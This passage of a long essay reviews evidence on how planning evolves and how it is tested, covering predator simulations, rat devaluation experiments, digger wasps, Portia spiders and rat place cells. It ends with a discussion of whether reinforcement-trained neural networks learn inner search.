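| Whole arena | 66 | 118 | 132 |

A longer planning horizon doubled the catch of predators that could see the whole arena but did not help short-sighted ones. Most of that gain came from the first and much smaller increase, from about 10 steps to 14, as gradual evolution would require. Very fast and very slow predators gained little from a longer horizon, because the fast ones could rely on running and the slow ones failed however they hunted.

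These figures also show how an energy requirement can create a gap. Suppose that each increase in γ used as much energy as 11 catches provide. A predator that saw the whole arena would gain a net 41 catches from the first increase and 3 from the second. One with a medium field of view would lose a net 1 catch from the first increase and gain 3 from the second, so selection acting one step at a time would leave it where it was.

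Pratt and colleagues did impose penalties on both sight and planning, although they chose the sizes themselves. When the penalty on sight was small, the best predator saw far and planned far ahead. A large penalty on sight favoured short sight and a short planning horizon, even if the penalty on planning was no larger than before. This agrees with Mugan and MacIver's result, from agents that learned their own behaviour.

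The agreement is weaker than it seems, because γ controls how much credit training gives to actions whose benefits come later, not how much the network searches. The trained network has a memory and may use it to plan ahead, but it may equally have learned good reactions, such as cutting the corner when the prey nears an obstacle. The experiment therefore shows when far-sighted behaviour helps, whether or not planning produces it. It also involved no evolution, since the researchers assigned the predators' designs and the predators did not reproduce.

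*Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (Lakhman and Burtsev, 2012) describes a simulation in which agents evolved in a world of eight switches. An agent could flip one switch at a time, and it earned a reward for flipping certain switches in the right order. The reward for that sequence then dropped to zero and took 30 steps to recover, so repeating a single sequence was not the best strategy. Each generation had 250 agents, and those that collected more reward had more offspring. The neural networks that controlled the agents began with a single neuron between input and output.

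Over 5,000 generations, the agents evolved a short-term memory, so they could take different actions in the same situation depending on what they had done before. Some behaviour depended on at least four earlier states, and a slower mechanism could carry information across up to 30. This allowed an agent to alternate between two cycles of actions, collecting the rewards of one while the rewards of the other recovered.

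How the networks grew is relevant to the problem of useless intermediate steps. One kind of mutation copied a neuron with all its connections and halved the strength of the outgoing ones, so the pair initially did the same job as the original. Later mutations could then give the copy a new function. New strategies likewise arose mostly by extending or combining old ones. Agents also evolved more successful behaviour when the switches occasionally flipped at random, but frequent flips ruined every strategy.

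Lakhman and Burtsev did not test for planning, and alternating between two cycles doesn't require it. An agent can remember the last four states without being able to predict the next four. Their result shows that selection can build memory, one ingredient of complex behaviour, from almost nothing in a world where extra neurons carried no fitness penalty.

### From water to land

Vertebrates began to move onto land nearly 400 million years ago, and MacIver and Finlay report from fossil evidence that their eye sockets tripled in size during the transition. *Tiktaalik*, which probably still spent most of its life in water, already had the larger eyes. They were on top of its head, so it could look out over the surface.

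Larger eyes would have improved an animal's sight far more in air than under water. If an eye grows from 10 to 30 millimetres across, the calculated distance at which it can detect a dark disc 30 centimetres wide increases from 7.2 to 7.7 metres in coastal water, but from 480 to 1,076 metres in air by daylight. Eyes need a lot of energy, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land* (2017) points out, so growing larger ones for so little extra range under water would have been wasteful. Above the surface, each small increase in eye size let an animal see more of its surroundings. It could use this to find food on the shore without planning, so long sight could have evolved first and made planning worthwhile later.

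The second part of this history is conjecture. Mugan and MacIver related their grids to real habitats by comparing the gaps between obstacles with the gaps between plants and other structures. Planning had a significant advantage over habit only in grids that resembled land, not in those that resembled open coasts or coral reefs. The advantage was greatest where open and enclosed areas alternated, as in a savannah. The comparison is indirect because it matches only one statistical property of the habitats. The simulations also increased the range of sight at most 15-fold, whereas the move to land increased it about a hundredfold.

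If seeing far on land were enough to produce planning, the first land vertebrates should have become planners, but Osvath and Johansson doubt that they did. Amphibians still have the Mauthner neurons that trigger a fish's instant escape response, and they still depend on water and move over small areas. Reptiles are a more serious problem for this idea. Many have good eyesight, and they have lived in the same landscapes as mammals and birds for hundreds of millions of years, yet there is little evidence that they plan.

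Mugan and MacIver offer three explanations for the lack of evidence that reptiles plan. Reptiles may plan, but nobody has studied it properly. They may be too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. Or the benefit of planning may be too small to outweigh the demands it places on a cold-blooded animal. Mugan and MacIver find the last explanation the most promising. A 10°C rise can triple the speed of some neural processes, and among animals over a kilogram, warm-blooded species have brains 10 to 40 times as large relative to their bodies as cold-blooded species do. On this view, reptiles could also have benefited from planning, but it demanded too much of their slower, smaller brains.

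Osvath and Johansson emphasise food more. Mammals and birds eat roughly ten times as much by weight as active reptiles of similar size, so they have to search for food efficiently. An animal with a mental map of its surroundings could imagine several places to look and go to the most promising. The figures for food and neurons are measurements, but that planning evolved to find food is a hypothesis.

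Mugan and MacIver also doubt that animals first planned while being chased by predators. They suggest that early mammals, guided mainly by smell, first planned when they arrived in a new territory, to work out a route to an insect nest that avoided a predator's den. Once the route was familiar, they would have followed it by habit. This task would have suited a weak planner because the den and the nest don't move. The animal has time to think and doesn't need to replan at every step. No simulation described here tests that situation.

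Fossils rarely preserve enough evidence of brains to show when planning evolved. Bennett sets out three conditions for placing the origin of an ability in a particular group. Varied members of the group should have it and use corresponding brain structures for it, earlier branches should lack it or produce it in a different way, and it should have been useful to the group's first members. Planning would plausibly have been useful to early mammals, but the second condition depends on whether and how reptiles plan. Birds also appear to plan, though Osvath and Johansson think they evolved the ability separately. If reptiles plan with the same brain structures, the ability may instead go back to the common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles, a cold-blooded animal that lived about 325 million years ago.

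## How do experimenters tell a goal from a habit?

To find out whether reptiles or any other animals plan, researchers need a test that an animal can't pass by habit alone. Watching it do something useful isn't enough, because planned and habitual behaviour look the same until something changes. A rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet that drops out may predict the pellet and want it, or it may press only because pressing produced food in the past.

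Anthony Dickinson tests whether an action is goal-directed by changing either the outcome's value to the animal or the action's effect on the outcome, then seeing whether the animal adjusts. He proposes that a goal-directed action must depend on both. A rat should stop pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and it should also stop if pressing no longer affects how much food arrives. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes these as tests for a desire and for a belief about what the action does. In a planner, the outcome evaluator serves as the desire and the world model as the belief.

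### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings the rats ate far less of the food. A comparison group had the same pellets and injections at separate times and so did not develop the aversion. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything, and the rats with the aversion pressed less.

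One step of lookahead is enough to produce this result. The rat predicts that pressing will bring a pellet and gives the pellet a low score. Habit can't produce it, because the stored value of pressing comes from training, when the pellets were still good, and pressing was never followed by illness.

Experimenters have to run the final test without reward, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the stored value of pressing the lever is 10, and each press moves it a tenth of the way towards the value of the reward that follows. If the lever still delivered pellets and the rat now valued them at −10, three presses would lower the stored value to 8, then 6.2, then 4.6. A rat with only habits would soon press less, and the experimenter might take this for planning. If the lever delivers nothing, the stored value falls to 9, 8.1 and 7.3, whether the rat likes the pellets or hates them.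 Any difference between the groups must therefore come from what they learned away from the lever.

The rats might still press less because illness has made them sluggish. To rule this out, experimenters can train each rat to perform two actions, each for a different food, and then devalue only one food. Carruthers reports in *On being Simple Minded* that the rats then give up the action that produced that food, whereas a sluggish rat would do less of both.

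In people, researchers can also look for the predicted outcome in the brain. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, scanned 59 people as they played virtual slot machines. Each machine had one correct lever, which produced a casino chip worth money, with a picture of either a house or a face. In some rounds the casino refused one kind of chip as counterfeit, so players did better to pull the wrong lever on machines that produced that kind. Activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex indicated which picture was coming before it appeared. People with a stronger signal in some of this area adapted better when a chip lost its value. This would be expected if they chose by predicted outcomes, but it is only a correlation, and Stein and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

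### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but makes the action useless for getting it. Suppose that a pellet arrives in 20% of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever, and never otherwise, so pressing raises the chance of a pellet by 20 percentage points. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 20% of the seconds without a press, food is still as likely to follow a press, but pressing no longer raises the chance of getting it. A rat that compares pressing with not pressing then has no reason to keep pressing.

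Carruthers reports that rats press less as the causal connection weakens. But even when rewards arrive regardless of what the rat does, some happen to follow a press. If a sound accompanies the rewards that don't, rats keep pressing as though pressing produced the rewards. People who press a space bar to make a figure appear on a screen make the same mistake. One explanation is that both rats and people attribute the outcomes that come with a sound to the sound, so the remaining outcomes all seem to come from their own action.

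*The three principles of action* describes a harsher version of the test, in which pressing the lever stops the food from arriving. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing, while a rat acting from habit should keep pressing.

The results are harder to interpret than those of devaluation because the rats still receive food during the procedure. A rat could gradually learn by habit that resting or grooming is followed by as much food as pressing, without any idea of what causes the food. This may be one reason why *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) calls sensitivity to the outcome's value the "gold-standard criterion".

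### How practice makes a habit

The same animal can pass the devaluation test early in training and fail it later. In 1982 Adams gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded lever presses before devaluing the food. In the unrewarded test that followed, devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 presses but not in those trained with 500.

Repeated actions may become habits because planning becomes less worthwhile as habitual values become more accurate, as Sezener and colleagues' model suggests. Dickinson has proposed another explanation. A rat that presses a lever at a high, steady rate hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses the evidence that pressing causes the food. An experiment by Klossek and colleagues (2011) supports this explanation. They trained some participants with a choice of two actions, each producing a different video clip, and others with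 one action at a time. They then showed everyone one of the clips until they were tired of it. Participants who had trained with a choice picked the action that produced the other clip, while those who had trained without one picked both equally. Both groups had performed the actions equally often during training, so repetition alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that longer training produces habits in people. Gera and colleagues mention one successful experiment, from 2009, and several failed attempts to repeat it. They suspected that laboratory sessions were too short and artificial, so they built a phone game that 133 people could open whenever they liked. Each visit to a distant planet cost one unit of gold and brought back 15 units about one time in three. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others,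 players saw a message that their warehouse was full and they could keep no more gold until the next day. The game also hid the result of each visit, as in the unrewarded test with rats.

In the study's statistical model, visits fell from the day before by about 88% after short training and by 77% and 72% in two groups with long training. Players with longer training made about twice as many pointless visits relative to their usual number, but they still gave up most of their usual visits. The evidence for habit is not entirely consistent, because a score for each person's flexibility, which the researchers had specified in advance, did not differ reliably between short training (average 0.47) and long training (0.45). A further analysis suggested that the long-training players included a habitual group and a goal-directed group, a difference that an average would hide.

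Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, reproduced the effect of training in a simulated robot. It had to escape from a T-shaped maze, where the left exit paid 1,000 points and the right exit 500. The robot's controller produced two "intentions", which are sets of numbers that guide movement. It computed a habitual intention directly from the camera image, and a goal-directed one by searching for an intention whose predicted result matched a picture of the exit it was meant to reach. It then averaged the two, giving more weight to the more certain one:

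combined intention = (habit / *v*(habit) + goal / *v*(goal)) / (1/*v*(habit) + 1/*v*(goal))

Here *v* is the variance of each intention, a measure of its uncertainty. If both variances are 1, habit and goal get equal weight. If practice reduces the habit's variance to 0.25 and the goal's stays at 1, the habit gets 80% of the weight.

Han and colleagues trained agents for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, with 50 agents at each length. They then made the left exit worthless, replaced its picture with one of the right exit, and watched the next two runs. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly switched to the right exit, but the switch was weaker after 160,000 or 320,000. Some agents started towards the left exit and then turned round.

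When the agents went on learning after the change, those with longer training also took longer to recover. Habit explained only part of this delay. Once the reward disappeared, the agents' habitual intentions became less certain, so they relied more on the goal-directed system, which was also slow to adjust. If animals work in a similar way, a rat that keeps pressing for worthless food may be planning with outdated information. The simulation can't establish that animals work this way, because the researchers designed the rule for combining the two systems.

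### Learning what to want

A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet learned that the food's value has changed. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then tested them hungry and without reward. Hunger alone didn't detectably change their pressing. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. An animal has to learn from experience how much an outcome is worth in a given state, which psychologists call *incentive learning*.

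The same is true when hunger falls. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, confirmed that hungry rats press less when they become less hungry only if they have previously eaten the pellets in that state. Heyes and Dickinson describe a similar result with thirst. Making hungry rats thirsty instead changed how they worked for sugar water only if they had already tried both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Even an aversion needs this kind of learning. According to Carruthers, rats that fall ill after eating a food stop working for it only once they have encountered it again.

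As Carruthers summarises it, Dickinson explains this by proposing that rats have two levels of motivation. Basic drives such as hunger determine how rewarding a food is when the rat eats it. The goals that guide the rat's actions are representations of particular foods, which acquire their value from the rat's experience of eating them.

So the strength of a want is partly learned. A planner with an accurate world model may still have an out-of-date outcome evaluator, and it will then plan competently for something that no longer suits its needs. The thirsty rat in the maze could turn right at once only if it had already learned, there or elsewhere, what water is worth when it is thirsty. Incentive learning also makes a failed devaluation test ambiguous, because the animal may be acting from habit or may not know the outcome's new value.

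### Are the tests too strict?

Savanah (2015), in *Can Rats Reason?*, argues that even passing the test does not show that a rat reasons. A rat that reasoned that a lever brought sickening food should stop pressing it altogether, but most experiments find only a reduction. People in the phone game also kept making some visits after reading that the warehouse was full. Savanah anticipates such comparisons and replies that people, like rats, may sometimes act without reasoning. But a mixture of planning and habit would also produce a partial reduction. His standard is conscious reasoning with concepts, which is much more than planning requires. For example, a chess program plans, even though in his view it does not reason.

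Other critics object that Dickinson's criteria exclude too much. In a 1990 paper, Heyes and Dickinson argued that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the two had combined rationally to produce it. According to Heyes and Dickinson, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because a researcher can always blame a failure on some other assumption. Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests neglected the animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

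Heyes and Dickinson agree that a single experiment can't be decisive, and they use the thirsty rats to show how a researcher could wrongly conclude that an action was not goal-directed. They worry that people too easily see beliefs and desires everywhere, even in a sunflower turning towards the light. Such explanations have content only if someone specifies what evidence would count against them. They think natural surroundings can't provide that evidence. Evolution has already fitted reflexes to those surroundings, so a reflex and a reasoned action will look alike until an experimenter creates an unusual situation.

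One such situation is an *omission schedule*, in which an action prevents the reward. In Wayne Hershberger's experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although this was the wrong way to get the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching worked, because they got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson answer with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the signal no longer predicted food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two of these cycles in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the pigeon start pecking again. The reply is persuasive about this kind of pecking,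 which seems to be an automatic response to a signal for food, but it doesn't show what the same bird might do in other tasks.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that an action could fail the tests and still reveal a mental state, such as a bee's map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could know that the map represents anything to the bee unless the map guides behaviour that makes sense given its contents.

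The philosopher Carruthers offers evidence that maps guide behaviour in this way. In one experiment, rats found food in two rooms of a maze, a small dark one and a large white one. The next day, the experimenters fed them in a different white room and gave them shocks in a different dark room. Back in the maze a day later, the rats went straight to the white room. They had never received a shock in the maze, so they could not have learned this choice from its consequences there. The experiment works much like outcome devaluation, except that it changes the value of places instead of foods.

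Carruthers concludes that Dickinson is wrong to require a representation of causes. A bird flying to a hidden store of seeds needs to know where the seeds are, but it doesn't need to think that flying in a certain direction will cause it to arrive. Carruthers also rejects the assumption that behaviour without such thoughts must be either innate or conditioned. When two people threw food to a flock of ducks, one twice as fast as the other, the ducks split two to one between the throwers within a minute, before many of the ducks had received any food.

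Carruthers's objection is a good one for the study of planning. An animal can use a map to predict where a movement leads without having any general idea of causation, and if it uses the map to compare destinations, it has both a world model and search. But having a map isn't enough for planning, because a bird that flies to the one location it remembers may not be comparing anything. Experimenters also need evidence that the bird considered alternatives.

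## Which animals plan, and how far ahead?

An animal that compares alternatives should sometimes choose well in a situation it has never met before, and it may hesitate before choosing. Researchers have looked for these signs in insects, spiders, rats and people. In each case, a process simpler than planning might produce the same behaviour.

### A wasp at her burrow

The most famous evidence that insects act mindlessly comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported what happened when he moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight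 in.

Keijzer (2013) shows in *The Sphex story* that this was only part of Fabre's report. All the wasps he tested in that colony behaved the same way, but those in a second colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The next day, at another site, he again found a wasp that was fooled every time. Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were a minority, which suited his view that insects act from instinct, not reason.

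Most later writers repeated only the forty rounds. A 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells left out the second colony but mentioned that George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, had seen a wasp change her behaviour after several rounds. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who apparently took the story from this book, left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name when he retold it in 1963. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then quoted Wooldridge, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

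The Peckhams' wasp gave up the extra visits after four to seven rounds. Later researchers found that one species of a related genus, *Ammophila*, could make up to twenty visits, while another made no more than three or four. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps fifteen times, to a different place each time. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten pulled the prey in sooner, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

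Wasps therefore vary a good deal, but the test shows little about planning whatever the result, because a wasp may have a good reason to go back inside. Some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly useful because prey pulled in backwards easily gets stuck.

A wasp also doesn't have to plan in order to stop. If each visit slightly weakened her tendency to make another, she would eventually skip it. A small difference in how fast the tendency faded could explain why one colony changes after three rounds while another is still going after forty. This explanation wouldn't require the colonies to differ greatly in intelligence, which the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out is unlikely for two colonies of the same species.

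A female digger wasp of one *Ammophila* species looks after several nests at once. She inspects each nest without bringing prey, then stocks it according to how big the larva is and how many caterpillars are left. Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that a single inspection affected how much food the wasp brought that day and the next. This takes a good memory, but the wasp would not have to predict what the larva will eat. A rule such as "bring more if the store is low" would be enough.

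Walter Teschner watched another wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs as she turned, and got it into the burrow. Teschner took this as a new strategy. The wasp may have worked it out in advance, but she had already had six chances to learn from failure.

### Slow choices in insects

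In *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, Waddell and Park (2025) propose treating deliberation as a basic mental process, measured as the delay between a sensation and a response. By this measure insects deliberate, because they take longer when a choice is harder. For example, when a fruit fly has to tell apart two concentrations of the same odour, certain neurons fire later the more similar the concentrations are.

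The usual explanation is that the brain accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a fly turns towards one of two odours once it has collected 12 units of evidence that it is the stronger. If the odours are very different, the fly might collect 3 units per second and decide in 4 seconds. If they are nearly the same, it might collect only 1 unit per second and take 12 seconds. Even when it takes longer, the fly is only gathering evidence about the odours in front of it, without predicting what would happen if it turned either way.

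The same is true of some cases that seem closer to planning. Before a female fly lays an egg, activity in a small group of neurons builds up over minutes, at a rate that depends on how good the surface is compared with the alternatives. Her choice affects her offspring's future, but she need not imagine that future if evolution has already made good surfaces attractive. Up to ten seconds before a fly turns, activity elsewhere in its brain can predict the direction. This shows that the fly prepares the movement early, which it can do without expecting a particular outcome.

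An animal that simulates its options should take longer to choose when there are more steps to simulate, even if the options are easy to tell apart. A delay that grew with the number of steps would therefore be better evidence of lookahead. The insect experiments that Waddell and Park describe instead varied how hard the options were to tell apart.

### A spider that takes detours

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that prey on other spiders, is the strongest candidate for planning among small-brained animals. *Extended spider cognition* describes how one species hunts. It watches a spider in a web, then sets off on a roundabout route, often losing sight of its prey. Once near the top of the web, it lowers itself on a thread until it can grab the other spider.

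Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested this behaviour in the laboratory. They put a *Portia* on a platform from which it could see two raised routes made of bent rods, with a dead spider hanging at the end of one. To reach either route, the *Portia* had to climb down and walk to the pole where the route began, and from the ground it could no longer see the prey. In some versions, the correct pole was in the opposite direction from the prey, or beyond the wrong pole.

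Spiders that chose a pole mostly chose the right one, and the preference was statistically significant in five of the six arrangements. They had grown up in the laboratory and each took the test only once, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error. But many spiders chose neither pole, and 35% of those that chose correctly gave up before reaching the end. Spiders on the wrong route gave up more often, and almost half of them did so at the top of the first pole. They could not see the prey from there on either route, and Tarsitano and Jackson don't know how the spiders could tell they had gone wrong.

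In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) uses the spider *Portia* as an example of an animal whose behaviour people wrongly explain by beliefs and desires. He relies on an account by the psychologist Louise Barrett, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's field of view determines which way it moves at each moment. In her account, this simple visual rule brings the spider to its prey by the most direct available route. Okasha concludes that the spider is not planning.

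Later experiments are strong evidence that the spider is not guided only by what it sees at each moment. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested fifteen species on a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From the top, the spider could see two walkways, only one of which led to prey. All fifteen species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the other. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, give the total as 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect ones. The experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left the tower, so it had to retain some information from its earlier view.

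In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, the same two researchers, Cross and Jackson, then tested whether *Portia* takes a detour only when it needs one. A long walkway always led to the display, and in half of the trials a causeway also led straight to it. The display held either dead spiders or pieces of dry leaf, and a wall hid it from any spider that had left the tower. A spider could also leave the apparatus by climbing a low wall at the back.

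| Display | Causeway | Went straight ahead | Took the detour | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The leaves rule out the idea that the spiders follow any walkway they see. With prey on display, most spiders took the detour only when there was no direct way across. Still, 22 of them went to the water's edge where the causeway would have been, and only 12 of the 38 that chose the detour finished it within 45 minutes without doubling back.

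Cross and Jackson say that results like these don't fit Barrett's account. But the experiment did not vary the horizontal lines in the spider's view, so it did not test her rule directly, and a modified version could still fit the results. From the tower, a spider might trace the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to its start, and then remember only that place. It would be searching the scene in front of it instead of an internal model of the scene. This would not be planning in the sense used here, because the spider would not need to predict anything.

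*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers need not assume the simplest explanation of *Portia*'s behaviour until they have evidence against it. Jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory for arachnids, and *Portia* hunts many kinds of prey that behave differently, so complex mental abilities would not be surprising. This is a fair reason not to dismiss planning, but it can't show how the spider chooses a walkway.

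Even if *Portia* does plan, the experiments don't require it to plan a series of decisions. The walkway to the prey has three segments, but the spider only has to choose where to start. Cross and Jackson think that spiders that reach the start of the walkway simply follow it from there.

### Rats at a fork

Rats have passed outcome devaluation tests, which suggests that they predict what an action will bring. Their behaviour in mazes suggests how they might do this. Osvath and Johansson recount that in the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed rats pausing at forks and looking in different directions before they moved. He proposed that they were trying out the options in their heads. Psychologists call this pausing and looking *vicarious trial and error*.

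The pause alone could be like the fly's, but recordings from the rat's brain provide more evidence. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can work out which place they represent from moment to moment. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats came to a decision point, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then the other, as one would expect if the rat were simulating its options one after another.

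Other experiments suggest that such activity helps the rat choose. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from rats in an open arena where food was often available at a place the rats knew. Before a rat set off for the food, its place cells fired in sequences that traced a path there from its current position. These sequences predicted the route the rat was about to take, even when it had not made that journey before. In 2017 Kevin Miller and colleagues trained rats on a version of the two-step task. When they temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus, the rats' choices showed less planning. However, silencing the hippocampus may disrupt a rat's map as well as any simulation that uses the map, so this result doesn't prove that the sequences themselves guide the choice.

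Some results suggest otherwise. Alyssa Carey and colleagues (2019) put rats in a maze similar to the earlier example, with food on one side and water on the other. They made the rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others. During pauses, sequences of place-cell activity tended to represent the side that the rats did not prefer that day. In a maze with eight arms, Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that sequences during pauses did not predict where the rat would go next. The sequences more often represented places where the rat had found food earlier or had not been for a while. This looks more like maintaining memories than planning a journey.

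These findings suggest that not every such sequence is a plan, but they don't rule out planning at forks. Both studies examined brief bursts of activity during rests, which differ from the forward sweeps that Johnson and Redish saw. A planner also has to simulate the options it rejects, so a sequence that doesn't match the next choice could still be part of planning. A better test would be to change which path the cells represent while the rat hesitates, and see whether its choice changes too.

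### How far ahead people look

People can report their plans but may not know how many moves they considered, so researchers estimate lookahead depth from their behaviour. Precise estimates are difficult in chess because the game is so complicated, and many laboratory tasks end too soon for deep planning. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published a study of a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, each trying to get four in a row.

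Researchers built a computer model that plays somewhat like a person. It scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, searches further along promising moves, and sometimes overlooks things. The researchers adjusted the model until its choices resembled a particular player's, which let them estimate how far ahead that player searched. The model also predicted how long players took to move and where they looked, which makes it a more believable description of how they thought.

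Players planned further ahead as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a large collection of games from a phone app. In the model by Sezener and colleagues, practice instead makes planning shallower, probably because the task is different. A rat that runs the same maze every day can learn a good value for each turn, but a player of this game keeps meeting new positions, so planning stays worthwhile. Practice may also make planning easier. Experienced players were better at remembering and reconstructing positions, and holding a position in mind should make it easier to imagine the next one.

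A step means something different in each task, so it is fairer to compare people with other animals by how many successive choices a task requires them to consider together. In the gem puzzles, people sometimes had to consider eight. The experiments described here show at most that wasps, spiders and rats compare their immediate options, although some of these animals may be capable of more.

### One ability or several?

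Within our own species, it is reasonable to see planning as a single ability that grows. The same person can look one move ahead or several, depending on the problem, and the depth increases with experience. The differences between the wasp, the spider, the rat and the chess player may not reflect the growth of a single ability.

It is much less convincing between species. According to Bennett, the common ancestors of insects, spiders and vertebrates were probably small worm-like animals that steered towards food and away from danger about 600 million years ago. He thinks they could also learn by association, because honeybees, molluscs and rats share many detailed features of this kind of learning. Habits may therefore have a common origin. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* makes a similar case for working memory, which holds information in mind for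 a short time. It cites *Portia*'s detours as evidence that jumping spiders can keep a plan of action in working memory.

Nothing suggests that these early worms planned. So if *Portia* plans, its ancestors and ours must have evolved the ability separately, perhaps from some of the same inherited parts. Bennett considers the evidence strong that memory for particular events also evolved separately in mammals, birds and the group that includes octopuses. Similarly, bats and birds separately evolved wings from the front legs they inherited from a common ancestor that could not fly.

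The evidence from animals therefore suggests several separate planning abilities more than different degrees of a single one. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because an ability that evolves more than once is probably useful and not too hard to evolve. But it doesn't show that planning developed in small steps, since rats did not descend from spiders or wasps. Comparing closely related species would be more informative. The fifteen jumping spider species that Cross and Jackson studied all eat spiders, whereas most jumping spiders probably hunt mainly insects, which may require less elaborate tactics. If the insect-eaters could manage only simpler detours, that would be better evidence of gradual change than any comparison between a wasp and a rat.

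## Do networks rewarded only for results learn to plan?

Researchers can save copies of a neural network throughout its training and examine what each copy computes, which they can't do for the evolution of the rat's brain. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a game board, into an output, such as a move, using adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training usually works by *gradient descent*, in which a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. In reinforcement learning, the result is a reward, such as points for solving a puzzle. The reward doesn't depend on how the network solves the puzzle, so training could produce a set of habits, a planner or some mixture.

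### Why training might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training will produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

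One reason to expect search is that it can be compact. A general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a maze solver even when the network only sees one maze. Similarly, the driver who learned 30 road segments instead of 380 routes had less to remember.

Variety is another reason. Hubinger and colleagues imagine that training has *P* units of effort to spend, and that the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Effort spent on tuning habits has to be divided among all *N*. A search mechanism, by contrast, can apply all of its *x* units of search to whatever situation it is in, but building it takes *f*(*x*) units of training effort. The effort that benefits each situation is therefore:

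(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search takes 100 units to build. With 10 kinds of situation, a system with only habits gets 100 units for each, while one with 5 units of search gets 55. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the system with only habits gets 1 unit for each, while the one with search gets 5.5.

This calculation assumes that search helps from the first unit. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent might never find a good search mechanism if the half-built versions perform badly. In the environment with 1,000 situations, if the first 300 units of effort spent on search brought no benefit, a system approaching that point would get about 0.7 units per situation instead of 1. As with the agent whose reward was always three steps away, the first small increases in planning ability would not help.

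### Why it might not

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 blog post, disputes the argument that networks learn to search because search is compact. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search that needs a lot of computation. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, perhaps 50 sequential steps of a hundred million multiplications each. Any computation it uses for search is unavailable for good habits, and because it has so many weights, it gains little from being compact. The post makes an exception for tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for habits to exploit.

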